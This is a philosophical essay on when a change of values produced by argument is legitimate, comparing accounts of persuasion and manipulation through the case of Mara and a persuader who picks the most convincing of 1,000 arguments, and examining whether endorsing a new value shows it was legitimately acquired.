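# When a change of values produced by argument is legitimate: persuasion, manipulation and reasoning in unfamiliar circumstances

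## What does it mean to change someone's values by argument?

A person's values are what they care about for its own sake and use to judge whether things have gone well or badly. Loyalty to friends, the survival of a language and the absence of pain in animals can all be values. Values change over a lifetime for many reasons, including illness, migration, the company a person keeps and argument. Someone might read an essay about slaughterhouses, or hear out an opponent on the death penalty, and come to care about something that did not matter to them before. People count many such changes as moral progress, but they attribute others, also brought about by words, to indoctrination or manipulation.

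A value change here means a lasting change in what a person cares about, as distinct from what they know about how to get it. The change is legitimate if the way it came about gives no one, including the person, a reason to discount the new value. Philosophers disagree about which ways qualify, and the dispute has lately reached AI safety research, where Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent the legitimate kind.

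The word "lasting" excludes short-lived shifts like the one reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026). In that experiment, people talked for at most ten minutes with a language model that acted as a thinking partner, named no values and pushed in no direction. Their reported priorities moved toward personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale, or a third to a half of a standard deviation, compared with people who got AI material without a conversation. The shift soon faded. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, would still count it, since they define value change as any change, temporary or not, in how a person rates or ranks a value on a questionnaire. On the stricter definition, the conversation made some values more salient without changing them. Other conversations may have deeper effects. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in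 human moral values* (2026) reports effects that persisted.

### Four changes that look alike

Suppose a woman named Ines lives near a marsh that she thinks the council drained years ago. When a neighbour tells her that it is still there, she changes her belief about the marsh without changing what she cares about.

Ines likes a quiet walk. When she learns that the marsh path is emptier than the park, she starts going there on Sundays. Her view of the means to a quiet walk has changed, so she now wants to use the marsh path, but only for its quiet. If a road opened beside it, she would walk elsewhere without regret.

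Ines has always said that she loves nature, and a friend asks whether a golf course would do as well. She finds that golf courses leave her indifferent. She had been using "nature" to mean land that nobody manages. She has clarified a value by finding a better description of a concern she already had.

A woman who has watched the birds on a marsh for some years comes to care that they survive. She would send money to help them even if she lived on the other side of the world and knew she would never see the marsh again. Ten years earlier she would have sent nothing, although she knew the same facts about the birds. Philosophers call what a person wants for its own sake a final value, so this is a change in her final values.

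We can sort most cases by imagining that the facts were different. A person who wants something only as a means stops wanting it if it no longer works, but a final value remains. This test can't distinguish a clarified value from a changed one, because both survive it. That distinction depends on how the person would have answered earlier. If the younger Ines would have given the same answer about golf courses whenever and however anyone asked her, she clarified a value she already had. If she could as easily have reached the opposite answer by talking to someone else, the conversation partly produced her answer.

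Moral arguments usually do several of these things together. A person may read in a pamphlet on fishing that fish feel pain, which is a factual claim. If she already cares about pain wherever it occurs, that claim is enough to change what she eats. A reader who cares only about human pain would also have to start caring about the pain of fish.

### Whether values change at all

The clearest evidence that final values can change is that they develop as people grow up. Children do not hold adult convictions about marriage, war or the arts, and the same early inclination can develop in different directions. A child who hates unfairness may become a trade unionist or a libertarian. Adults are also often uncertain what they value. Someone undecided about the moral standing of insects has no settled attitude to report, and she may come to care about something new as she makes up her mind. Some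 experiences also change people in ways they cannot foresee. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative experiences. Becoming a parent is the usual example, since someone deciding whether to have a child does not yet know what she will care about once she has one.

Surveys support a modest version of this. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used long-running German data from a group of peace activists and from a representative sample, and found that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of what drives the later changes: events that affect a whole society (such as war or economic crisis), physical decline with age, and turning points (such as marriage or retirement). *Human Values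 Across the Lifespan* finds that between the ages of 18 and 75, the older people are, the more weight they put on conservation (security, tradition, conformity) and the less they put on openness to change. But comparing people of different ages cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of the history each generation lived through, and *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only a handful of studies that followed the same adults over time.

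It is also unclear what the questionnaires measure. Bardi and Goodwin mention research on matched groups of Finnish school pupils and students, in which those who answered after the attacks of 11 September 2001 rated security higher, and stimulation lower, than those who had answered before. These ratings of importance don't show whether the later group had come to care more about safety or cared about it as much as before but now saw the world as more dangerous.

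Economists have built a whole theory on the idea that the values stay put. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed to explain behaviour on the assumption that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. One of their test cases came from the economist Alfred Marshall, who had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker redescribed this. What people want is music appreciation, *M*, which they produce from listening time, *t*, and from a stock of skill, *S*. Their satisfaction, *U*, depends on *M* and on everything else they consume, *Z*:

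$$U = U(M, Z), \qquad M = M(t, S)$$

Listening to music builds skill, so a practised listener gets more appreciation from an hour at a concert than a novice does. The same appreciation then takes less time, and people choose more of something when it becomes easier to get. A person therefore listens to more music over the years, while the function *U* stays the same.

Ines's love of birdwatching fits this scheme well enough. Perhaps she always enjoyed absorbed attention, and practice made birds a rich source of it. Her donation from abroad fits badly, since it buys her no birdwatching. A defender can reply that she enjoys thinking of herself as generous and, if that fails, can suppose some deeper constant. But a constant that fits whatever Ines does can't help predict what she will do next. Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis can't be proved directly and defended it as useful in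 economics. A simpler version of this view, found outside economics, is that people only discover what they already valued. This requires a finite mind to already have attitudes toward things it has never conceived of.

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, bring harder cases: a businessman who survives a plane crash and gives his life to charity, and a racist who drops his racism after he becomes close to a new neighbour of another background. One can insist that these people merely learned something, but Dietrich and List find the explanation unsatisfactory, and they offer a model that does without it. Every option *x* has several dimensions, and at any time only some of them, a set *S* (no relation to the listener's skill), move the person. The worth of the option is the sum of its values on those dimensions alone:

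$$u_S(x) = \sum_{j \in S} v_j(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the position of the option on dimension *j*, and $v_j$ is the value the person gives that position. Preferences can change when a dimension enters or leaves *S*, even if no belief about the options changes. For example, a poor man who grows rich may stop caring about poverty while still remembering everything he knew about it, and it is hard to describe that as learning. However, the functions $v_j$ are constant in this model, so a determined opponent could call them the person's real values and treat changes in *S* as changes in attention.

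This dispute matters less to the question of legitimacy than one might expect, because a person can be wrong about having discovered something. Bardi and Goodwin describe a standard procedure in research on attitudes: the experimenter asks people to write an essay or give a speech against their own position, and afterwards many of them hold the position they argued for. In studies that applied the method to values, participants "realized" that a value had a different priority for them than they had supposed, and did not think they were changing. So an assignment that someone else chose can lead people to feel they have found out what they cared about all along. Anyone who prefers to speak of discovery can still raise the question of legitimacy by asking when a discovery of this kind is genuine.

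Bardi and Goodwin doubt that direct persuasion accounts for much value change, because values are central to people's self-image and people resist open attempts to change them. They think new surroundings and repeated cues account for more of it. But they also cite experiments by Maio and Olson in which asking people to give reasons for their values caused the values to change. Many values are truisms that people have never had to defend. When people already had established reasons for a value, it stayed stable because they could produce counterarguments. Hardly anyone has such reasons for their values on matters that nobody has faced before.

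### Judging outside the range of experience

The vocabulary for this comes from machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples. A program's training distribution is the range of cases it learned from, including how often each sort of case turned up. Let *X* be an input, such as a photograph, and *Y* the correct label for it. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call new cases in distribution when

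$$P_{\text{train}}(X, Y) = P_{\text{test}}(X, Y)$$

and out of distribution when the two sides differ. Only under the equality does a good record on the training examples give much reason to expect good results on new ones.

A new case can differ from the training examples in more than one way. Suppose that a program has learned to tell dogs from cats, and that the dogs in its examples stood on grass. If it is shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, the picture is strange but the right answer is still "dog". Tamang and colleagues call this covariate shift. If it is shown a fox, which looks rather like a dog, neither of its labels is right. This is semantic shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a medical model that moves from one hospital to another, and adds that a program may also fail because it relied on a shortcut, a feature that went along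 with the right answer in training but does not elsewhere. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, for programs that learn by trial and error, that calling a case out of distribution does not specify which of these has happened.

For people, the training distribution is the range of situations in which their evaluative habits formed and in which regret, reproach and bad results corrected them. Everyone's habits of judgement about killing formed in a world where, whenever someone died, the body stopped, the memories were lost, nobody could speak to that person again, and nothing brought them back. If a computer program could reproduce someone's mind in full, these things would no longer always happen together. If one of two running copies were deleted, something would have stopped for good, but the memories would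 survive and the person's friends would still have someone to talk to.

Destroying a copy of a person may be an unfamiliar kind of killing, as a dog in a raincoat is still a dog, or it may be something the word "killing" doesn't cover, as "dog" doesn't cover a fox. Somebody can check a machine's label for a photograph, but there is no agreed list of right answers about copies. For both machines and people, though, a good record on familiar cases is weak evidence of reliability on unfamiliar ones. This affects how much a person's approval of her own verdict can count.

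### How strong a piece of evidence is

If being convinced by an argument is evidence for its conclusion, one can ask how strong the evidence is. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

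Ines wakes up and wonders whether it rained overnight. At this time of year it rains on one night in five, so the odds of rain are 1 to 4. She looks out and sees a wet pavement. The pavement is wet on 90 mornings in 100 after rain, and on 30 in 100 after a dry night, because the council sometimes washes the street. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. She multiplies the odds by this ratio and gets 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Rain is now much more likely than it was before she looked, but still less likely than not.

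She can repeat the step with further evidence. If the soil in her walled yard is also wet, and that observation has a likelihood ratio of 4, she multiplies the odds of 3 to 4 by 4 to get 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. This is valid only if the two observations are independent given the weather. If the council's hose had wetted both the street and the yard, she would be counting the same evidence twice.

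If the council now washes the street every night, the pavement is wet every morning whatever the weather. The ratio is then 1 / 1 = 1, and seeing the wet pavement leaves the probability of rain at 20 per cent. The pavement looks the same as before, but now she would always have seen it wet, even without rain.

### Mara, in two versions

Suppose that digital copies of people exist and that Mara believes deleting one is killing. After weeks of argument, she comes to believe that deletion is harmless as long as another copy of the same person keeps running. Looking back, she approves of the change. She thinks she sees the matter more clearly now and would not want her old view back.

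She learned no new fact about how copies work. In Dietrich and List's terms, two dimensions used to motivate her: whether this particular copy goes on, and whether any copy of the person goes on. Only the second still does. Deleting one of two copies affects only the first, so she no longer minds what she used to abhor. Someone might say instead that she has discovered what she cared about in persons all along. Either way, she would now allow something she would once have made sacrifices to prevent.

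In version A, a friend of Mara's stumbled on the argument, found it convincing and passed it on. He believes it.

In version B, a persuader first decided that Mara should come to think deletion is harmless. He then had 1,000 arguments written for that conclusion and sent her the one he thought most likely to convince her.

Mara reads the same text in A and B, so the argument is equally sound or unsound in both. She spends the same weeks on it, raises the same objections, and ends with the same view and the same approval of it. The only difference is how the text came to be on her desk. Does that difference affect whether her new value is legitimate, and does her approval settle the question?

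## What separates persuading someone from manipulating them?

In version A, a friend persuades Mara. Whether the persuader in version B does the same or manipulates her depends on what manipulation is. Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but have no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who has failed to convince Tonya with reasons and now tries other tactics. He might charm her, nag her, exaggerate the advantages of the choice he prefers, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. These tactics are neither force nor rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as influence with transparent goals that succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.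 Mara's case is harder to classify than Tonya's because the persuader sent her an argument and she scrutinised it for weeks.

### What the influence does to the person

Manipulation might be defined as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) attributes a definition of this kind to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015). Under that definition, an attempt to change behaviour is manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as its reputation suggests, because a message too brief to notice would make someone want a drink without her considering whether to want it. Framing is a more realistic example. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 per cent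 survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. A surgeon who picks the wording for its effect steers the patient by something the patient wouldn't accept as a reason.

It is hard to say how much reflection an influence must engage to avoid being manipulative. If a little is enough, almost nothing Irving does is manipulative, since Tonya thinks about most of it. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a politician who is sceptical of all religion but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. This looks like manipulation, yet it relies on the voters' reasoning, because they have to infer that he is one of them. If an influence must instead work through reasons alone, the definition counts too much as manipulation. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may give a smoker no new information, and a man who dresses up for an interview gives little evidence of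 what he is like on other days, but few people would call either manipulative.

No definition of manipulation that mentions only the text and its effect on Mara's reasoning can separate the two versions of her case, because the text and her reflection on it are the same in both. If the argument contains a framing trick, the trick also works on her in version A, where a friend passes the argument on in good faith.

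The same is true if manipulation is a kind of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this view in their 1986 history of informed consent. They describe a patient who takes a drug, though he isn't convinced that he needs it, because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Nobody has forced him, but the doctor has made refusing unpleasant. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail fit this pattern well. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, doesn't fit it, because he uses insinuation rather than threats to make Othello believe that his wife is unfaithful. For this reason most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Pressure plays no part in Mara's case, since nobody in either version penalizes her for disagreeing.

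Secrecy looks like a more promising way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, but it doesn't cover every case. In a 2019 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. Framing, misdirection and making someone doubt her own memory all fit this definition. Nagging and guilt trips are the standard counterexamples, because the target can hardly fail to notice them. Some philosophers have tried to repair the view by requiring only that the manipulator hide his intentions, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide his intentions either.

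For Mara, the verdict depends on what counts as the influence. She knows the argument is working on her, but in version B she doesn't know that someone picked it out of 1,000 for its expected effect on her. If the picking is part of the influence, then B involves hidden influence and A does not. Even so, B might not meet the second half of the definition. If the persuader would have answered truthfully, she could easily have found out where the text came from by asking him.

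Franklin and colleagues also report the philosopher Ben Colburn's related argument that subliminal ways of changing preferences interfere with autonomy because they leave people with preferences whose origin they can't correctly understand. Mara would explain her new view by repeating the argument. That explanation is nearly complete in version A, but in version B it leaves out why she encountered this argument and none of the other 999, and she doesn't know that anything is missing.

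### What the influencer is trying to do

If the text and the reader are the same in both versions, the difference must lie in the sender. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation by the sender's intention. He pictures a person's beliefs, desires and emotions as levers, each with a proper setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what she thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what matters. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move one of another person's levers away from its proper setting, as Iago does when he gives Othello false beliefs and then stirs up his jealousy.

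The definition also covers cases without deception. For example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing the restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knew what he wanted to eat, so he has told her nothing false. He wants her to feel sympathy and give his wishes more weight than they deserve this time.

People disagree about which emotions are fitting and which facts are relevant, so the definition has to specify whose standard applies. Noggle chooses the influencer's. One of his reasons is that lying works the same way, since a man who says what he believes isn't lying even if he is wrong. Another is that a rule against manipulation is of little use unless people can tell when they are breaking it. So the same technique can be manipulative when one person uses it and harmless when another does. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that the listener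 feels what the speaker thinks the situation calls for, is offering a kind of advice.

On this account, Mara's friend does not manipulate her, because he believes the argument. Whether the persuader does depends on what he thinks of the argument, which the story leaves out. If he thinks that deletion is killing, or that the text rests on a fallacy, he manipulates her, because he is trying to give her a belief that he regards as faulty. If he sincerely believes the conclusion and thinks the argument sound, he does not manipulate her, however many alternatives he went through. But Noggle also counts the deliberate omission of relevant information as manipulative, so a sincere persuader who thinks that Mara ought to take the selection into account, and does not mention it, falls short by his own standard.

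A third possibility is that the persuader has no opinion on whether deletion is harmless. Perhaps someone pays him for each person he converts, and he has never considered the question. He isn't trying to mislead Mara, since he doesn't care whether her beliefs end up true or false, but that indifference doesn't seem to excuse him.

Gorin argues that we should expect this sort of indifference from manipulators. He starts from the philosopher Claudia Mills's remark that a manipulator judges reasons by whether they work, and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good. But manipulators who care only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works better, so a person can manipulate someone using only sound arguments.

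He supports this with cases against weaker and stronger versions of the claim that manipulation interferes with reason. In one, Jacques believes that life is worth living only if God exists. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence, intending that Jacques will kill himself, which he does. James exploits no lapse in Jacques's reasoning. One might answer that Jacques still acts on a bad reason, and that James takes advantage of it.

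Gorin therefore adds cases in which the reasons are good by any standard. In one, a man plans to tell a woman an enormous lie in two months, and first tries to gain her trust by giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In another, a candidate cares only about global warming, which won't win her the election. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and starts on the climate policies that most of her voters oppose. We can even suppose the popular policies were the right ones.

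Defenders of the older accounts can reply that these people do create a false belief about themselves. The man wants his victim to think him honest while he plans to deceive her, and the candidate wants voters to mistake her priorities. That would already be manipulation on Noggle's definition. If the reply works, Gorin's cases don't show that manipulation can occur without trickery. They still show that one can't detect manipulation by checking the arguments for errors, which is what matters for Mara.

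Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, agrees with Gorin about the cases. In one of Klenk's own, a politician who cares nothing for the environment discovers that voters do, and wins office by giving them good arguments for protecting it. Klenk considers whether the voters have broken some standard, perhaps a rule against acting on insincere influence. He objects that manipulation would then be the attempt to make people break a rule about not being manipulated, which comes close to a vicious circle. He prefers to locate the fault in how the influencer chooses a method. Someone who persuades wants the other person to see the reasons, and would change methods if the first one didn't make them clear. A manipulator wouldn't bother to, which is why Klenk calls manipulation negligent influence.

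Klenk means care about the method, not necessarily about the other person's welfare or goals. He doesn't think a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine is manipulative just because the marketer who put it up is indifferent to the lives of the people who walk past. He also thinks his account deals with the emotional blackmailer who says "eat the food I cooked or I will hurt myself", a case that Noggle's original definition handles badly because the blackmailer needn't be trying to produce any faulty belief or feeling. Noggle answers in a 2025 book that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake.

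Klenk's formal statement adds a second condition, that the method the influencer chose would in fact reveal reasons, and counts a failure of either condition as manipulation. Read literally, this makes Mara's friend a manipulator if the argument he believed in turns out to be worthless. But he was only mistaken, and a theory that explains manipulation as carelessness should distinguish manipulation from honest mistakes, as the first condition does on its own.

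It gives a clear test for version B, which is whether the persuader would have sent Mara a different text if this one had been just as convincing but unsound. As the story stands, he ranked the arguments only by how likely they were to convince her, so he would have sent it anyway. Klenk would therefore count him as a manipulator, and so would Gorin, who in later work describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Mara's friend, by contrast, would have dropped the argument if he had found a flaw in it.

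The fact that everybody selects arguments doesn't mean that anyone may choose them for their effect on Mara. She was bound to meet some selection, since a speaker has to begin somewhere, and the friend, too, passed on one argument and left others out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice so as to steer people towards an option. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

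The objection does show that choosing arguments for their persuasiveness isn't enough to make someone a manipulator. A good teacher also uses the explanation her pupils are most likely to accept, but she chooses among explanations she believes are correct. If the persuader had first thrown out every argument he thought unsound, he would pass Klenk's test as well.

### If the persuader tells her

The obvious remedy is for the persuader to be open. He could begin his message to Mara by explaining what he wants her to believe and how he chose the text.

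Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives the best case for thinking that disclosing a method of influence would make it acceptable. In his example, Anna gives Bob sound arguments for a view on abortion that she sincerely holds, but she leaves out some true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and he thinks it normally wrongs Bob. An omission counts as rational manipulation only if Bob has no compelling reason to expect it. Jurors know that courts keep certain evidence from them, and customers know that salespeople are trying to sell them something, so they can allow for omissions or look elsewhere for information. Bob assumes that Anna is giving him the full picture, which makes her case more convincing. Her method fails what Breakey calls a sunlight test, because it works only as long as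 Bob doesn't understand it.

Something similar holds for a sincere persuader in version B who hides the selection because he fears it would put Mara off. Mara would surely want to know the text's history before making up her mind, even though it isn't evidence that deletion is harmful, unlike the facts about the fetus, which Bob might see as evidence against abortion. Once the persuader has told her, she can refuse to read on, ask to see the other 999, or find someone to argue the opposite case.

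The accounts nevertheless disagree about whether disclosure makes a difference:

| What makes influence manipulative | Version B, undisclosed | Version B, disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| It fails to engage reflective choice | No more manipulative than A | No more manipulative than A |
| It applies pressure | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| It is hidden | Manipulative, if the selection is part of the influence | Not manipulative |
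| It leaves out what the listener would want to know | Manipulative, if he left it out for fear of losing her | Not manipulative, if he told her everything of that kind |
| It aims to lead the person astray | Manipulative, if he thinks the belief or the argument faulty | The same |
| It is indifferent to whether the person sees reasons | Manipulative, if an unsound argument would have done as well | The same, unless his motive has changed |

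In the last two rows, whether the persuader is manipulating depends on his attitude, which a confession may not change. Noggle points out that people often know someone is tempting them or playing on their emotions, yet the attempt is still manipulative and may still succeed. Gretel, for example, can see that Hansel is sulking. If the persuader thinks deletion is killing, he is trying to get Mara to accept what he regards as a dreadful error, and he goes on trying after he has told her how he picked the text.

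Disclosure can also be used to manipulate. The man who planned the enormous lie told his victim only the truth for two months to gain her trust. A persuader might likewise admit to having selected his arguments because he has found that the admission makes readers easier to convince. Breakey holds that a persuader who mentions awkward evidence only in the small print, so that nobody will take it in, is still suppressing it.

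So disclosure removes one complaint, that he withheld information from her. It doesn't improve the argument or make him care whether the argument is good.

### A wronged person and an unreliable value

After so many definitions and counterexamples, some philosophers have given up on finding the right definition. Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) reviews the attempts and raises the suspicion that no definition captures manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. Mara may complain that the persuader treated her badly, or she may worry that she now has a value she shouldn't trust. Philosophers in this debate often treat these as one complaint, and an answer to the first as an answer to the second.

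Mara can have reason to be wary of a new value even if the person who persuaded her has not wronged her. Suppose he is thoroughly decent and believes that deletion is harmless. He discards every argument in which he can find a mistake, sends Mara the most convincing of the rest, and tells her exactly what he did. He isn't trying to mislead her, he isn't indifferent to reasons, and he has hidden nothing, so it is hard to see how he has wronged her. But his check removed only the mistakes he could recognise. If some bad arguments got past him, choosing the most convincing of the remaining arguments favours one whose mistake Mara will also miss. How strong a reason she has to be wary depends on how many bad arguments are both hard to fault and easy to believe.

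In a starker case of the same kind, Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear in another man doesn't manipulate him, because the racist thinks the fear is justified. Noggle would instead criticise the racist for his racism. The other man would do well to get rid of the fear whether or not the influence counts as manipulation.

The answers can also differ the other way round. Suppose a man who has never thought about marshes hears Klenk's politician and comes to care about the birds for their own sake. Years later he reads in her diary that she never cared about the environment and said whatever would get her elected. He has a fair complaint against her, and he has a reason to re-examine her arguments, since she would have used bad ones if they had won more votes. If he finds that the arguments are sound, and that people with nothing to gain from his vote had accepted them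 on other grounds, the diary gives him no further reason to stop caring about the birds.

Breakey's own cases lie in between. Suppose Anna is right, so Bob ends up with a true belief. She has still wronged him by making a decision that was his to make. His belief is also fragile, because he may abandon it when he learns the facts she left out. Leaving out those facts causes both the wrong and the fragility, which may be why they are so easy to confuse.

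A person can have a complaint about being influenced even when no harm comes of it. Greenspan mentions Tom Sawyer, who pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence until his friends pay him for a turn. They come to no harm, but Tom has still used them. Philosophers disagree about what makes manipulation wrong, when it is wrong, as much as they disagree about how to define it. The wrong may have to do with autonomy or with treating people as instruments, but none of the leading answers settles whether whitewashing is worth doing.

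The legitimacy of a change of values depends on whether anyone has reason to discount the new value, so the worry about trust is directly relevant. The complaint about how the person was treated matters mainly as evidence of such a reason, because a persuader who doesn't care whether arguments are sound has done nothing to keep bad ones out.

Sometimes no person does the persuading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries different content on a platform's users and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour, such as voting for a particular candidate. Philosophers disagree about whether it manipulates anyone, since it has no intentions of the ordinary kind. Some blame designers who took too little care, and others say it manipulates only in a looser sense. If Mara had met her argument through a system like this, she might have nobody to blame, but she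 would still have to ask whether the system would have shown her the argument just as readily if the argument had been unsound.

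## Does endorsing a new value show that it was legitimately acquired?

After weeks of argument, Mara approves of her new view about deletion and of how she reached it. If someone suggested that the view wasn't really her own, she would probably say that she has thought it over and endorses it. Many philosophers would accept that answer.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave this answer its best-known form in a 1971 article on free will, and Gerald Dworkin developed a similar theory of autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own life. Both began by observing that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette, which is a first-order desire, and also want to be rid of the craving, which is a second-order desire. If he wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act, he has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

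Frankfurt compares drug addicts who have the same craving. One hates it and takes the drug against his own will, a second is glad to have it, and a third has no attitude to it. On Frankfurt's approach, called the hierarchical view, the second addict endorses his craving, so it belongs to him in a way that it doesn't belong to the first. Likewise, a value would be a person's own if they endorsed it.

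The word "endorse" is ambiguous. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) points out that identifying with a trait can mean merely admitting that one has it, as an addict can do while wishing the addiction gone. It can also mean approving of the trait, but on that reading people would escape responsibility for the faults they dislike in themselves. Endorsing a value most naturally means approving of it, as Mara does.

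Frankfurt thought the cause of the endorsement was irrelevant. In a passage quoted by Mele (2025) in *Moral Responsibility*, he writes that when someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as his responsibility is concerned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that on this view, an addict with an irresistible craving governs herself as long as she doesn't object to it. Part of the view's appeal is that nobody chooses her first values, so if people had to choose the causes of a value for it to be their own, nobody would have any values of their own.

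### When the approval comes with the value

The standard objection is that whatever installs a value can also install the endorsement of it. Mele's preferred cases involve what he calls radical reversal. In one, a woman has worked for years to become exceptionally kind. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and in the morning she acts on them. We can suppose that she wholeheartedly endorses her new desires, since the manipulators have removed everything in her that would have conflicted with them.

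Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, describes a related case of "psychological twins", two people whose minds are exactly alike. One developed in the ordinary way, and a neurologist gave the other her whole outlook against her will. Anyone who looks only at their present states of mind has to treat them alike. The neurologist can do this without destroying his victim's ability to reflect. Weimer explains that he can put the new values at the centre of her identity, so that she seldom questions them when she uses them to judge the rest of her life. Further reflection would then only confirm the values he gave her.

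Asking whether a manipulated person endorses her own endorsement doesn't settle the matter, because the manipulator could have installed that too, and the same question arises at every further level. Frankfurt tried to stop this regress, first by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments" and later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance towards them. Satisfaction may stop the regress, but it doesn't show that she acquired her values legitimately, because a competent manipulator would leave her fully satisfied with them.

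Some philosophers accept the result. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* defends the view that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to their moral responsibility, though manipulators clearly wrong the people they manipulate. Even if that is right, it doesn't make the values legitimate. We could blame the woman for a murder and still think that she has good reason to distrust what she now cares about. The manipulators could have given her a passion for opera or for arson, and she would have approved of either. Because she would have approved whether or not the value deserved it, her approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, in the terms of the wet pavement example.

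Mele therefore adds the condition that a person's values must lack a certain kind of bad history, though they need not have a good one. To show why a good history isn't needed, he imagines Athena, a woman who comes into existence by magic with a full set of values, any of which she can drop at will. If such a being is possible, he sees no bar to her values being her own, although she has no past. In the bad history he has in mind, someone is suddenly manipulated, without her consent, in a way that overturns values she was herself responsible for and leaves her nothing of her old outlook to resist with. In earlier work, which Weimer discusses, Mele called the problem bypassing. The person acquires an attitude in a way that bypasses her capacities to assess and revise her values, and as a result she is practically unable to shed it.

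None of this happened to Mara. She used those capacities for weeks, and as far as the story goes she could still change her mind if she met a good objection. Her value meets Mele's conditions in version B as easily as in A. Dworkin's own safeguard, "procedural independence", might rule out her value in version B, because it requires reflection to be free of manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning. But the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* notes that those conditions must then be spelled out, and philosophers disagree about whether the persuader manipulated Mara at all.

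### Telling her how it happened

John Christman proposed a test that considers how a person acquired an attitude but leaves the verdict to her. In his 1991 version, as Weimer reports it, an attitude is autonomous if the person approved of how it developed, or would have approved if she had considered it, and if the approval doesn't come from a lack of rationality or self-awareness. In his later version, an attitude can be her own only if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically and at length, in light of an adequate account of where it came from.

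Education shows the merit of asking whether people endorse a value once they know how they acquired it. A boy's teacher makes him learn poems he detests, and at thirty he loves poetry. If she tells him exactly what she was doing, he is likely to thank her. But a man whose community taught him never to question its rules may be just as thankful. Christman can disqualify him if the upbringing damaged his ability to reason, and the *Personal Autonomy* entry likewise holds that someone whose schooling took away her power to question her own attitudes is governed by her "programmers". But an upbringing can also leave that power intact while giving the person very few other ideas to consider.

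Religious conversion is a harder case. Suppose a widow joins a church in the months after her husband's death. She later learns that the church sends its friendliest members to the recently bereaved because grieving people are more likely to join. A sceptic in her position would feel used, but the widow says that God sent those people when she needed them. She may be right, but she is using her faith to judge how she came by it. Weimer sees the same problem in Christman's later test, since a person's response to her own history depends on her present state of mind, which is what is in dispute. The neurologist who changes his victim's values can also make her not mind that he changed them.

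Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who, after careful thought, makes herself dependent on heroin to study the experience first-hand. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to stop, but by then she can't. Because she approved of how her desire for heroin developed, the desire will always satisfy Christman's 1991 condition. Mele thinks this result is plainly wrong. He proposed that a person autonomously keeps a desire only if she could get rid of it or doesn't rationally judge that she should. Christman's later test also gives the right answer about Alice, because she is thoroughly alienated from her craving. Its answer is more doubtful for a contented addict who knows that the drug made her contented and doesn't care.

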